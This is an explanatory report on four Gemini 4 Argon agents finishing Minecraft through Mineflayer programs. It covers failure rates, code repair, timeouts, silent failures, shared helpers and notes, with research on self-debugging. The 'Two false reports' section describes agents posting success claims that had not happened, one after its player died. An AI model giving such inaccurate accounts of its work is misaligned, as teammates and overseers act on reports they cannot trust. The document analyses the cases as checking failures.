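The Argon team played version 1.20.4, so its Eyes should have led to a corner. Chunk corners have coordinates that divide evenly by 16, and the published crossing fits exactly:

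- 432 = 27 × 16
- −1376 = −86 × 16

Only one in 256 positions on the map is a chunk corner, so this is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Players filed the bug reports, and Mojang's tracker marks the second as unconfirmed, but the copy of the Minecraft Wiki also describes the corner as the target. The run's measurement agrees with both.

This means janesick's estimate was correct to the nearest block. The staircase must have been at x = 436, z = −1372, less than six blocks from the crossing. The portal room is also about 43 blocks from the staircase, so nearly all of the apparent error is the distance between two rooms of the same stronghold.

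A gap like this is normal. wiki.ronlab.site's *Stronghold/Structure/Portal Room* states that the portal room never appears within five rooms of the staircase, so even a perfect triangulation misses it. In an older bug report, Mojang's *Eyes of Ender point to stairs after reloading a world*, the Eyes in a test world first led to one place and then, after the player reloaded the world, to the staircase. The report's coordinates put those two places 43 blocks apart horizontally as well, which is a coincidence but shows that the distance is not unusual.

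The two rays also didn't give the stronghold's height, because the program used only x and z to find where they crossed. It recorded the Eye's height in flight, but using it would not have helped, since Mojang's *Eye of ender doesn't point toward correct y-level of stronghold* lists 1.20.4 among the versions in which an Eye does not lead to the right depth. The portal room was at a height of −30, more than 90 blocks below sea level.

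According to the Mojira entry, a human player who digs straight down at the crossing can miss the stronghold if it extends east or south from the corner. The agents had an easier way to finish the search, because once a player was near the crossing, a program could use Mineflayer to search the surrounding rock for the portal's frame and get its exact position. But the player had to get there first, and the team did not reach the stronghold until two and a half hours after janesick had located it.

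## Finding and repairing programs that fail

About 22 percent of the team's 2,783 programs, or roughly 612, ended in an error. Each player started a program every 141 seconds, so it hit an error about every 11 minutes. The players also died about every 11 minutes, but that is a coincidence. A program can fail while its player is safe and can keep running after its player dies.

Programs can also fail without an error. Some run past their time limit and leave code running that keeps moving the player. Others end normally, or report success, although the player has not done the job. Faldor and colleagues do not say how often either happened, or whether the 22 percent includes timeouts.

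### Programs that stop with an error

A JavaScript program *throws an error* when it reaches an instruction that it cannot carry out. Unless the code handles the error, the program stops there and the agent receives a message, which usually includes the type of error and its location in the code.

The iron-mining program shown earlier could stop for several reasons. If the player's stone pickaxe has worn out, the search of the inventory finds nothing, and the program stops at the line that equips the pickaxe. If lava surrounds the ore, the pathfinding plugin may find no route, and the program then stops at the line that walks to the ore. In both cases the code is correct, but the agent has to change its plan by making another pickaxe or choosing other ore. The program could also stop because the agent misspelled a function name, which it can correct without changing the plan.

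Language models are good at repairing misspelled and missing names. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models short Python problems and up to five attempts at each, passing back the error message after every failure. On HumanEval, the models eventually repaired about 77 percent of the programs that used an undefined name and about 66 percent of those with syntax errors. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) describes a similar result and attributes it to the error message, which shows where the mistake is.

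Repairing a program is harder in Minecraft than in these tests because a program may have changed the game world before it crashed. If it crashes after digging three of seven blocks, it has already moved the player, worn down the pickaxe and opened a tunnel, and the agent's next program has to start from there. In the tests, a crashed program leaves nothing behind, so the model can run the corrected version from the beginning.

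*MineEvolve* (2026) presents a Minecraft agent designed around this problem. After each step of a plan, the agent records whether the step succeeded, what changed in the inventory, the type of any failure and whether the player was making progress. When failures repeat, it keeps the finished part of the plan and has the language model repair only the rest. For example, if the player cannot craft a tool because it has no crafting table, the agent adds a step to get one. It also rejects advice too general to act on, such as "try again".

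With GPT-5.5 as the planner, this agent succeeded in 40.2 percent of attempts at the harder tasks, such as making diamond equipment. Optimus-1, an older agent that used the same network to control the player, succeeded in 31.4 percent. The comparison does not isolate the effect of repairing plans, because the newer agent also stores skills from its successes.

### Programs that run out of time

A program can keep running after its time limit because JavaScript has no general way to stop an asynchronous function from outside. A function paused at an `await` continues when the action it is waiting for finishes, even if the agent has moved on.

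Suppose a program is mining ore to the east when its 60 seconds run out. The agent reads that the player is badly hurt and writes a new program to take the player west to the base. But the old program is still running, and when it finishes digging its current block, it sends the player to the next one. The pathfinding plugin follows only one destination at a time, so the player turns around and heads back east. The new program may then stop with an error even though its code is correct.

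The agents' remedy was a counter that makes leftover code stop itself. Faldor and colleagues do not print the counter's code, but it could work like this:

```js
// Illustrative sketch, not the agents' own code
global.latestRun = (global.latestRun || 0) + 1;
const thisRun = global.latestRun;
const isCancelled = () => global.latestRun !== thisRun;

for (const p of ores) {
  if (isCancelled()) return;
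  await bot.pathfinder.goto(new goals.GoalGetToBlock(p.x, p.y, p.z));
  if (isCancelled()) return;
  await bot.dig(bot.blockAt(p));
}
```

The counter is on the global object, so it remains after any one program ends. Each program adds 1 to the counter when it starts and saves the result as its own number. If the mining program is number 41, the counter goes up to 42 when the agent starts the next program. Before its next step, the mining program compares its number with the counter and stops because they differ.

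This works only if the old code contains the check and reaches it. A player in the middle of a long walk keeps walking until the walk ends or the new program cancels it. In this version, the old code also keeps running until a new program starts, so the player may keep mining for a minute or more while the agent reads and thinks. That could be useful or dangerous, depending on what is nearby.

A program can also have its own time limit. The loop in janesick's program for tracking an Eye of Ender had one, and it also called a function named `isCancelled()`, which was presumably based on the counter.

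The counter appears in 1,519 programs, about 55 percent of the total. Most of these may not have timed out, since the agents had to add the counter before they knew whether a program would. But its frequency shows that the agents considered leftover code enough of a problem to guard against.

After a timeout, the agent also has to find out what the program managed to do. *EvolvingBrain* (2026), a study of agents that learn from stored lessons, describes a Minecraft agent that had to make a piston. Its search for ore timed out after taking the player from a height of 28 down to 4 without getting any new iron. The system then retrieved lessons from similar earlier failures, which helped the agent recover. An agent without such lessons kept rewording its search and never got the piston. This is only one example, but it shows why running the same search again is often a poor response to a timeout,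 since the search had already failed once and the player was now 24 blocks deeper.

### Programs that fail silently

The iron-mining program has a flaw of this kind. Deep underground, iron ore is a separate type of block, `deepslate_iron_ore`, but the program looks only for `iron_ore`, so it could find nothing even when the player is surrounded by iron. The loop would then run zero times, and the program would end without an error and return the player's health and inventory as usual. Its log would show that it had found no ore, and the agent might wrongly conclude that the area had no iron.

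The program could also dig up all the ore and still fail, for example if the iron fell into lava before the player could pick it up. To catch both problems, the agent can compare the inventory before and after:

```js
// Illustrative sketch, not the agents' own code
const count = name => bot.inventory.items()
  .filter(item => item.name === name)
  .reduce((total, item) => total + item.count, 0);

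const before = count('raw_iron');
// ... the mining loop goes here ...
if (count('raw_iron') === before) {
  throw new Error('The player gained no iron');
}
```

This check turns a silent failure into an error, which the agent is unlikely to miss. A low error rate is therefore not always a good sign. Some of the 612 errors may have come from checks like this one, and an agent that wrote no checks would have had fewer errors but would more often have mistaken a failure for a success.

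#### Two false reports

Faldor and colleagues describe two cases in which a player told the team about a success that had not happened. In one, a program written by auratian posted the claim in the chat. Two minutes later auratian withdrew it, explaining that "my previous chat was an unguarded script branch". A *branch* is a part of a program that should run only under certain conditions, and a *guard* is the test for those conditions. Without a guard, the program sends its message whether or not the attempt worked.

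In the other case, janesick burned to death while carrying twelve blaze powder. One second later, janesick's message that it was coming back with the powder appeared in the chat. Faldor and colleagues do not explain this, but a model call took about ten seconds on average, so janesick is unlikely to have written the message after dying. Most likely the message was already in a running program, which sent it without checking whether the player was alive. The team needed exactly twelve blaze powder for its twelve Eyes of Ender, so the others could have thought this part of the work was done, but gyldenia pointed out the contradiction within three minutes.

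Neither agent necessarily meant to deceive. The agent auratian wrote its announcement before the event and assumed that the event would go well, and janesick probably did the same. It is safer for an agent to have the program return the facts and to read them before writing to the team, but this takes another program and therefore more time.

Mistakes like these spread because the players act on each other's messages. By the time a correction arrives, a teammate may already have started another program based on the false report.

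#### Why checking matters most here

The general instructions to check the result of each action and to try new tools on short tasks before relying on them matter most for silent failures. An agent learns of a silent failure only if it checks or somebody else notices, whereas it learns of an error or a timeout without checking. Voyager used a separate critic to check results, but the Argon agents had to check their own.

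The run also had some outside checks. The server log recorded deaths and achievements regardless of what the players wrote, and the Observer was told to compare the players' claims with the record before reporting them. But the Observer did not advise the players on strategy, so a player with a false belief had to discover the error through its own checks or from a teammate.

Silent failures are harder to repair, even when a model knows about them. The closest equivalent in Arimbur's tests is a program that runs without crashing but gives the wrong answer. The models repaired about 45 percent of these on HumanEval, compared with 77 percent of errors from undefined names. On MBPP, a collection of mostly shorter Python exercises, they repaired about 63 percent. The message for these programs shows that the answer is wrong but gives little sign of why.

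Looking at what a program did at each step helps to find why it failed. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (2026) describes a calculation in Astropy, a software package for astronomers, that gave a wrong result without any error. The final output did not reveal the cause, so an agent had to inspect the intermediate steps. One agent used a debugger, a tool that pauses a program so that its user can examine its state. Each command showed only a fragment of that state, and the agent spent 29 rounds without making progress. A Minecraft agent can see more of what happened in a single run by logging the player's position, health and inventory after each action instead of only at the end.

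### What failures cost in a long task

With a 22 percent error rate, the agents would fail most long jobs if they could not try again. If a job takes ten programs in a row and each has a 78 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.78^10, or about 8 percent.

Retries change this completely:

| Retries allowed for each step | Chance of finishing all ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
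| One | 61% |
| Two | 90% |
| Three | 98% |

With no limit on retries, the player always finishes eventually. Each step takes an average of 1 / 0.78, or about 1.3, attempts, so the ten steps take about 13 programs instead of 10. At 141 seconds per program, the job takes about 30 minutes instead of 23.5.

This calculation assumes that one failure does not change the chance of another, and that each failure adds only the time for another attempt. If a failure instead sent the player back to the first step, the ten steps would take an average of 50 programs, or nearly two hours.

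Neither assumption held in the run. Many failures shared a cause. An agent that misunderstands a Mineflayer function will make the same mistake in every program that uses it, as happened with a quirk in crafting. Each server restart also interrupted all four players at once. Some plans, such as attacking the dragon while its crystals were healing it, could not work no matter how often the players repeated them.

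Failures also destroyed progress. When janesick burned to death carrying the blaze powder, somebody had to return to the fortress and fight more blazes. The server saved the world every five minutes and restarted from the latest save after a failure, so a restart could also undo a few minutes of work. Depending on where the player was and what it was carrying, recovering from a failure could take anything from one extra program to starting again from the beginning.

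The 0.78 figure is also only a rough guide to a single step. It averages programs that read the inventory, which rarely go wrong, with programs that fight monsters, which go wrong much more often, and it counts every silent failure as a success.

Even rare silent failures can do a lot of damage, because an agent does not retry a step unless it notices that the step failed. Suppose that 2 in every 100 steps that appear successful have actually failed (a made-up rate, since Faldor and colleagues do not report one). The chance that at least one of ten such apparent successes is a failure is then about 18 percent, however many retries the agent allows itself. If the agent checks its results and catches nine out of ten of these failures, the chance falls to about 2 percent.

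### Real feedback and the model's own guesses

Researchers had studied how well language models repair their own code for several years before the Argon run. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) described an early version of the method. A model writes a program and explains it in plain language, much as some programmers find mistakes by explaining their code line by line to a rubber duck. It then receives feedback on whether the program is correct, and writes a new version if it is not. The model learned to do this from worked examples in the prompt, without further training.

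The feedback came either from *unit tests*, which run the program on sample inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones, or from the model's own judgment. Chen and colleagues tried both kinds of feedback on translating 560 programs from C++ to Python and on solving the 500 problems in the MBPP test set. The table gives the percentage of correct programs with the form of explanation that worked best in each case. Codex was an OpenAI model for writing code.

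| Task and model | First attempt | Repaired without running the tests | Repaired with test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, Codex | 80.4 | 83.9 | 92.5 |
| Translation, GPT-3.5 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 92.7 |
| Translation, GPT-4 | 77.3 | 78.4 | 90.4 |
| MBPP, Codex | 61.4 | 66.2 | 70.8 |
| MBPP, GPT-3.5 | 67.6 | 69.2 | 74.2 |
| MBPP, GPT-4 | 72.8 | 76.4 | 80.6 |

Test results helped more in every case. On translation, GPT-4 gained 13 percentage points with them and only 1 without. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to be too confident in their first answers when they could not run the tests. With the simplest form of feedback and no tests, Codex's score on MBPP fell from 61.4 to 57.6 percent.

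Even with real feedback, the model still has to work out why a program failed. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) tested this step separately. Sixteen people explained what was wrong with 40 failing programs by GPT-4, so that each program had two explanations. GPT-4 then tried to repair the programs using either these explanations or its own. It succeeded 33.3 percent of the time with its own explanations and 52.6 percent with the human ones.

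GPT-4's explanations were obviously wrong in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the people. The people also sometimes wrote that they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did. Argon is far more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023, so it probably misjudges failures less often. But an agent can still draw the wrong conclusion from accurate feedback.

The Argon agents had one advantage because Mineflayer reports the state of the game exactly. If a program returns an inventory with no iron in it, the player has no iron. But nobody had written unit tests for killing a dragon, so for each small job the agent had to decide what would count as success and then ask for the right facts. If it didn't, it could miss a failure. In the case of janesick's false report, the game had recorded the death accurately, but the report didn't take it into account.

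### When to stop repairing and start again

A model that fails to repair a program can keep trying or write a new one from scratch. Olausson and colleagues compared these options using the same total number of programs for each, and found that trying several different approaches was more useful than repeatedly repairing one. On a set of 300 harder Python problems, GPT-4 solved 5% more problems when it wrote ten different programs and repaired each failed one once than when it wrote 20 programs without any repair. When it wrote only two programs and attempted ten repairs of each, it solved 3% fewer than when it wrote 22 new ones.

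Newer models get more out of repair. Arimbur compared up to five rounds of writing and repairing with five fresh attempts. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, solved 93.3 percent of HumanEval by repairing and 90.9 percent with fresh attempts, and repairing used less than half as much text. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did better with fresh attempts, solving 79.9 percent that way and 76.8 percent by repairing. The comparison is not quite fair, because the fresh attempts used a setting that makes the model's output more random. Still, it fits the idea that a model has to be fairly capable to gain more from an error message than from starting over.

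Most of the benefit comes from the first few repairs. In Arimbur's tests, the first two brought 76 to 95 percent of the total gain. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to ten repairs in tasks that included writing code, writing tests and translating programs. The first three or four produced most of the improvement, and there was almost none after the fifth to seventh.

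Kiecker and colleagues also found that the design of the system around the model affected this pattern more than the choice of model did. They tested two versions of one coding tool. When the model saw the tests before writing its first program, the first repair increased the number of completed tasks by about 5 percent. When it saw test results only after failing, the first repair increased the number almost tenfold. Much of the apparent benefit of repair came from information the model could have had from the start. The same should apply in Minecraft, where an agent can avoid some errors by reading the inventory before writing a crafting program.

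Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, described the decline with a formula. They measured how effective each attempt was at solving the problems that remained, and fitted the results to a curve:

```
E(t) = E₀ × e^(−λt)
```

Here E₀ is the effectiveness of the first attempt, t is the number of repairs since then, and λ is the rate of decline. For Llama 3.1 8B, λ was about 1.11, so each attempt was about a third as effective as the one before. Most of the 18 models lost 60 to 80 percent of their effectiveness within two or three attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved all the problems in about two attempts, which left too little data to fit a curve.

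A decline like this can occur even if the model isn't getting worse at repair, because models fix the easy mistakes first and later attempts face harder problems. To test whether the history of failed attempts also hindered repair, Adnan and Kuhn cleared it partway through and gave the model only the original problem, keeping the total at six attempts. If the remaining problems were simply too hard, clearing the history should have made no difference.

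Starting afresh helped in most cases. Llama 3.1 8B went from 72.6 to 82.3 percent when it started afresh after one repair, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 went from 84.1 to 92.1 percent. The gains were smaller for models that were already above 90 percent, and two models did slightly worse when they restarted too early. So a record of failed attempts can keep a model using a bad approach, at least for the mostly small models in this test.

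Repair can also make programs worse. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* describes a study of code translation in which repairs generally lowered the share of correct programs. After three rounds, every model's share was still lower than before the repairs.

These findings only partly apply to Minecraft. An Argon agent could not try ten programs from the same position and keep the best one, because each program changes the world for the next. It could abandon its code and choose another approach, but the player would still be wherever the last attempt left it. Clearing the history would also remove useful facts, such as the location of a lava lake, unless the agent had written them down. The best compromise is probably to drop the failed plan after two or three attempts but keep what the agent has learned about the world.

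It is unknown whether the Argon agents did this. Faldor and colleagues do not break the errors down by type or say how many attempts a repair usually took. The 612 errors could be mostly isolated mistakes that an agent fixed in its next program, or they could include long series of failed attempts at a few problems. The server saved every program with its output, so Google DeepMind could find out by grouping successive programs for the same job and counting how many it took to succeed.

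## Keeping code and lessons that work

Correcting a program does not change Gemini 4 Argon itself, so a repair helps later programs only if the agent keeps it somewhere. A repair kept only in the text the model is working from can be lost, because the agent has to shorten that text from time to time in a long run. Each agent could keep things outside that text in three places: the global object on its player's bot, the files in its workspace, and written notes.

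### Three places to keep things

The global object is the quickest to use, because whatever one program leaves there is ready for the same player's next one. Faldor and colleagues counted 146 pieces of state and code that the agents kept alive between programs. Of these, 42 were helper functions, and the other 104 were presumably values such as positions. A helper for walking with a time limit could look like this:

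```js
// Illustrative sketch, not the agents' own code
global.walkFor = async (bot, goal, ms) => {
  const timer = setTimeout(() => bot.pathfinder.setGoal(null), ms);
  try {
    await bot.pathfinder.goto(goal);
    return true;
  } catch (error) {
    return false;
  } finally {
    clearTimeout(timer);
  }
};
```

The function starts the player walking and sets a timer. If the player arrives in time, it returns `true`. If the timer runs out first, the function cancels the walk. The pathfinding plugin then throws an error, and the function catches it and returns `false`. Later programs can call the function in one line.

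Version control in an agent's workspace keeps earlier versions of each file, so an agent that breaks a helper while trying to improve it can go back to the version that worked.

Notes are plain text, and they suit things that are awkward to express in code, such as why a route is dangerous.

| Store | Contents | Who can use it | After a restart of the game server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global object | Values and functions | The same player's later programs | Unknown |
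| Workspace | Files and their history | The agent that owns it | Unaffected, because it is on another machine |
| Private memory | Notes | One agent | Probably unaffected |
| Shared memory | Notes | All the agents | Probably unaffected |

The game server restarted six times, and Faldor and colleagues do not say whether values on the global object survived. Node.js keeps these values in the memory of the bot's software, so they would have been lost if that software stopped when the server did. An agent can avoid this loss by saving a copy in its workspace or by including a helper's code in every program that needs it.

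A restart can also make a correct note wrong, because it returns the world to its last save without changing the notes. Suppose a player puts six blaze rods in a chest, its agent writes this down, and the server fails before the next save. After the restart the chest is empty, and a teammate who trusts the note wastes a trip.

### What the agents turned into helpers

The helpers included a loop that keeps a player afloat, a timed walk and a function that counts items. All deal with problems that come from playing through programs.

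A Minecraft player has about 15 seconds of air under water, but an agent took 85 seconds on average between programs. A player left in deep water when a program ended could therefore drown before its agent wrote the next one. Leftover code is useful in this case, because a loop that keeps running between programs can hold the player at the surface.

A timed walk prevents one blocked path from using up a whole program. Counting items helps to catch silent failures.

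### One crafting fix in 655 programs

Nineteen minutes into the run, gyldenia warned the team about a quirk in how Mineflayer handles crafting. At their average rate, the four agents would have run about 30 programs by then. A helper with the fix later appeared in 655 programs, about 24 percent of the total, and all four agents used it.

The agents shared the warning in words, but each had to add the fix, a helper function, to its own programs because one player's programs cannot call a function on another player's bot.

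Finding the fix early was valuable because so much of the game depends on crafting, from the first pickaxe to the Eyes of Ender. Nobody can measure the time it saved, since no player went without it for long. If one in ten of the 655 programs had failed without the fix (a made-up rate), then at 141 seconds per program, the failures would have taken about two and a half hours in total, or nearly 40 minutes for each of the four players.

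The figure of 655 may overstate how often the fix mattered, because it counts every program that contained the helper, including any that never called it. If an agent pastes the same block of helpers at the top of every program, the count rises even for programs that only make the player walk. The same caution applies to the stop counter, which appeared in more than twice as many programs.

### A lesson about fireballs

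Some lessons concern decisions, which are harder to put into a function. Ghasts are large floating creatures in the Nether that shoot exploding fireballs. Explosions in Minecraft destroy items on the ground, so a single fireball can destroy the belongings a player drops when it dies.

After a Ghast's fireball destroyed some dropped items, auratian posted a rule for the rest of the Argon team to follow. Two minutes later, janesick posted the cause and a fix. That gap was shorter than the average time between the start of one program and the next.

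Knowing the cause makes the rule more useful, because an agent that has only the rule cannot tell where it stops applying. An agent that knows about the explosion can work out that creepers, which also explode, threaten dropped items in the Overworld, and that items in a closed tunnel are fairly safe. Many systems that store skills leave out the cause. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) lists as an open problem procedures that are sound but come with a poor description of when to use them.

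Earlier teams of agents were worse at this kind of exchange. *Collaborating Action by Action* (2025) tested language-model agents on joint crafting, cooking and building tasks in Minecraft, and found that the best agents of the time struggled to communicate and to reason about the game world.

Even a good rule is less dependable than a helper, because a helper applies its fix every time a program calls it, while a rule works only if the agent has it in mind when writing the program.

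### What the instructions asked for

The agents' general instructions included keeping tools and lessons, but the agents decided which ones to keep. They chose to make helpers for floating, crafting and counting, and a rule about the lost items. It is unclear how much of this they would have done without the general instructions, because the only run included them.

The agents also decided for themselves when a helper was good enough to keep. Unlike Voyager, they had no critic to check a new helper before the rest of the team could use it.

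### Systems designed to learn from failure

Two Minecraft systems from 2026 build the habit into their software. *MineEvolve* turns successful steps into skills and failed ones into *remedies*. Each remedy records when it applies, the risky behavior and what to do instead. For example, if a player keeps moving around near a block without collecting anything, the remedy is to clear whatever is in the way or take another route.

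The system creates a remedy only when failures repeat or the player stops making progress, so a single accident does not produce a new rule. It then checks that the new entry is complete, that the agent can recognize when it applies and carry it out, and that it does not contradict a trusted entry.

The Argon team wrote its rule after one incident, which was hasty by this standard. But if the team had waited for a pattern, a player could have lost equipment in each repetition. An explanation like janesick's can partly replace repetition, because the others can check whether it makes sense.

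The researchers also varied the information the system used to write its remedies. The table gives success rates on the harder tasks, such as making iron tools and diamond equipment, with Qwen3.5-Plus as the planner.

| Source of the remedies | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Only whether each step succeeded | 27.1% |
| The model's free-form summary of the attempt | 30.0% |
| Detailed record: inventory changes, type of failure, progress | 37.1% |

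The free-form summaries, which are probably the closest to the notes a coding agent writes for itself, gave less than a third of the available improvement. Storing only remedies worked better than storing only skills, and storing both worked best. The whole system helped much less on easy tasks, where with one of the five planners it did slightly worse than Optimus-2, an older agent.

*EvolvingBrain* stores *Trap Skills*, which each describe a problem, its cause, how to get out of it and which actions to avoid. To test a Trap Skill, the model retries the task from the beginning with the skill available, and revises the skill if the problem remains. The Argon agents could not test their rules this way because they had only one world and it kept changing.

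The researchers measured success on a set of Minecraft tasks with three models. They also tested MMSkills, another system that gives a model stored skills.

| Model | No stored skills | MMSkills | EvolvingBrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57.7% | 69.8% | 73.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 69.8% | 70.4% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 70.1% | 78.8% |

EvolvingBrain, which builds a separate library for each model from only that model's attempts, added 11.6 percentage points on average. MMSkills helped the weakest model about as much but hardly helped the other two. This may be because strong models already know the standard procedures and gain more from a record of their own mistakes. If so, a model like Argon, which knew Minecraft well from the start, should benefit more from notes on Mineflayer's quirks than from notes on how to make a pickaxe.

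### A test that found no benefit

An agent may succeed at a later Minecraft task because it has a better pickaxe by then, or a base closer to the iron, rather than because it has learned. *MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is designed to rule this out. An agent first practices on one set of tasks. The researchers then reset the world and the inventory, so that only its stored experience carries over, and give it a new task.

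The researchers compared how agents that had practiced on related tasks and agents with no stored experience did on a new task. One control group had practiced on unrelated tasks, and another on the related tasks in shuffled order. The table gives the average share of the new task's stages that each group completed across five runs.

| New task | No experience | Related | Unrelated | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
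| Crafting with a different wood | 40% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Making a wooden tool | 32% | 20% | 16% | 24% |
| Making a stone tool | 15% | 5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

Related practice never raised the share of completed stages, and on both tool tasks agents did best with no stored experience. This evidence is weak because each condition had only five runs, and every confidence interval for the difference between related practice and the controls includes zero. The agents were also poor players by the standards of 2026. In a separate test of basic ability, most attempts ended before the agent had crafted sticks, so agents rarely reached a point where a lesson about tools could matter.

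Still, the objection behind the test applies to the Argon run, because its players kept their equipment, base and knowledge of the map, all of which made later programs more likely to succeed. The spread of the crafting helper shows that the agents reused code, but not how much reuse helped them compared with these other advantages.

### How stored code and notes go wrong

The two false reports of success circulated in the Argon team for only minutes. Bad helper code and notes can last much longer because agents return to them for hours. Most of the evidence on how this happens comes from other systems.

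#### Notes and code that go out of date

A stored skill may keep running without errors after it is no longer correct. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of skill libraries, attributes this to changes in the tasks, the tools or the checks around a skill. Agents are only moderately good at fixing such skills. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) tested six agents on updating skills for software projects after new releases. The best scored 69.7 percent, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents that act in the physical world.

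The Argon agents were mostly safe from this problem because they played one version of Minecraft throughout. Their notes about the world were more likely to go out of date, because a teammate can empty a chest or a creeper can blow up a bridge without anyone correcting the note.

#### Wrong rules that everyone follows

Sharing spreads a wrong fix as quickly as a right one. If gyldenia's fix had been wrong, the mistake could have reached almost a quarter of the team's programs.

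A wrong prohibition is especially hard to remove, because agents that obey it never find out that the forbidden action works. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a case from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen for robots. An agent spent 123 rounds improving its skills and adding outside models. Some notes about these models were filed wrongly and later blocked the agent from proposing them again. One of its skills for interpreting camera images grew to 3,056 lines. The robot failed at its task in all 486 attempts.

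#### Helpers that hide errors

The timed walk shown earlier can turn an error into a silent failure. When the player does not arrive, the helper returns `false`, and the program continues unless it checks that value. For example, the next line might drop twelve blaze powder for a teammate at an agreed meeting point. If the player is still 40 blocks away, it drops the powder in the wrong place, the program ends without an error, and the powder vanishes after five minutes.

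Without the helper, the failed walk would have stopped the program before the player dropped anything. An agent can restore this protection by adding a line that throws an error if the walk returns `false`.

#### Libraries that grow too large

As a library grows, an agent has more trouble finding the right skill. *Dynamic Agent Skills* reports that this often begins when the library has between tens and hundreds of skills. The four Argon agents had 42 helpers among them, at the low end of this range. *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026) reports that an unnecessary skill also takes up space in the model's context and occasionally causes a mistake.

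Regular maintenance helps in much larger libraries. *SkillOps* (2026) describes a system that removes damaged and duplicate skills and checks that one skill's output fits the next one's input. The researchers enlarged a library from 200 to 2,000 skills while raising the density of flaws from 15 to 90 percent. At the largest size, the system completed 80.5 percent of tasks, more than 31 percentage points ahead of the next best. Because the researchers added the flaws deliberately, the test measures how well the system works on a neglected library, but not how quickly a real one accumulates flaws.

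Checking a skill only when it enters the library does not prevent this decay. The Argon agents' instruction to try new tools on short tasks also covers only a helper's first use. For example, a walking helper that works in a forest may take a player too close to lava in the Nether.

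## Holding one goal through 27 hours of setbacks

Helpers and lessons cover how to do a job, but to finish the game, an agent also has to know which job comes next and how far the team has got. No model could hold 27 hours of play in its context at once, so the Argon team depended on summaries, written notes and the state of the game. These preserved its progress through six server restarts and 605 deaths, but the team still got stuck twice, for hours each time.

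### What carried the goal

A language model retains nothing between calls. On each call, the agent's software sends it the instructions and the working history, which together make up its *context*. Each program and its result add to the context, which has a maximum length. *Context compaction* replaces a long history with a shorter one, usually a summary of what has happened and what is left to do, so the model can continue.

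The agents had to drop most of their own writing from the context during the run. They used 1.35 billion input tokens and 16 million output tokens over roughly 24,000 calls, or about 56,000 tokens of input and 670 of output per call. A *token* is a fragment of text, about four characters on average. Each agent wrote around 4 million tokens. If all of them had stayed in the context, the average call would have included about 2 million tokens of the agent's own writing, some 35 times the actual input, before counting any results from the game.

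The final goal was the easiest thing to preserve because it fits in one sentence. It is harder to preserve details of unfinished work, such as who is carrying the blaze powder, which tunnel is safe, and what a teammate has promised to bring. A summary can easily omit these details because nobody knows yet that they will matter. The agents therefore also kept notes on work in progress outside the context, where they could reread them after a compaction.

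The game world held the rest, since chests keep their contents, portals stay lit and bridges stay in place. Minecraft's steps also have a fixed order, so the state of the world shows how far a team has got. An agent that had lost its whole history could list its player's inventory, find twelve Eyes of Ender and conclude that the team had finished hunting blazes and collecting pearls. But the world doesn't record plans or reasons. A program can also search only the part of the map near its player, so the agent still needs a note to know where to look.

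### Six restarts

The six server restarts stopped play for about 20 minutes in total. Saves were five minutes apart, so each restart could also erase up to five minutes of progress. Across all six, the expected loss is about 15 minutes, and the most is 30. Together, the stoppages and lost progress come to two to three percent of the run.

A restart could even help, because a player that had died since the last save would be alive again with all its belongings. The danger was that the notes did not revert with the world.

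Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) created this kind of mismatch on purpose in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They stopped an agent just after it had changed a database in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They then restored the database with or without the change, and told the next model that the change had succeeded or that it had failed. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then completed the whole task.

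| State of the database | Message reports success | Message reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change missing | 28% | 45% |
| Change present | 49% | 38% |

The models did better when the message was true, whether the news was good or bad. The top left cell shows what happens after a Minecraft restart, when the notes record a full chest but the chest is empty. To avoid being misled, an agent can check its last few minutes of notes against the world before relying on them.

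### From blaze rods to Eyes of Ender

The first long stall lasted nearly six and a half hours. The team already had blaze rods and ender pearls at the start, and making an Eye takes seconds, so they spent most of that time getting enough blaze powder home.

Twelve Eyes need twelve blaze powder, which players make from six rods. A blaze drops a rod only about half the time, so a full set takes around twelve kills in a fortress full of hostile mobs. The carrier then has to cross the Nether and return through the portal. The team lost a full set on the way when janesick burned to death.

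Each player died once every 10.8 minutes on average. If that rate were constant, a carrier would have a 63 percent chance of surviving a five-minute trip, 40 percent for ten minutes and 16 percent for twenty. The real risk varied greatly with the player's location and armor, so these figures are only a guide.

Splitting the load would have made the journey less risky. On the ten-minute trip, a team that sent 24 powder as two loads of twelve would lose everything 36 percent of the time. Sending eight loads of three would cut that to less than 2 percent. The average amount that arrives is the same either way, and small deliveries add up because powder in a chest at home stays there. The calculation assumes that trips fail independently, which may not hold when players travel together, since they can die together.

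The team later came close to losing all twelve Eyes, which ended up on the ground. The game deletes dropped items after five minutes, and the players recovered the Eyes with two and a half minutes left. At 141 seconds per program, that was enough time for about one more program. A teammate could have used up half the five minutes before reading a chat message about the loss. Without the rescue, the team would have needed another twelve pearls and twelve powder, after most of the previous morning's play had gone into the first set.

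### Nearly fourteen hours in the End

The second stall took up most of the 13 hours and 41 minutes that the team needed to kill the dragon after entering the End. In that time the dragon killed players 69 times, about once every twelve minutes.

The team could do this because an End portal stays open once players have filled its frame. A death sent one player back to the Overworld without its belongings, but the team did not have to repeat any milestones. Before the portal opened, a single death could have set the team back by hours.

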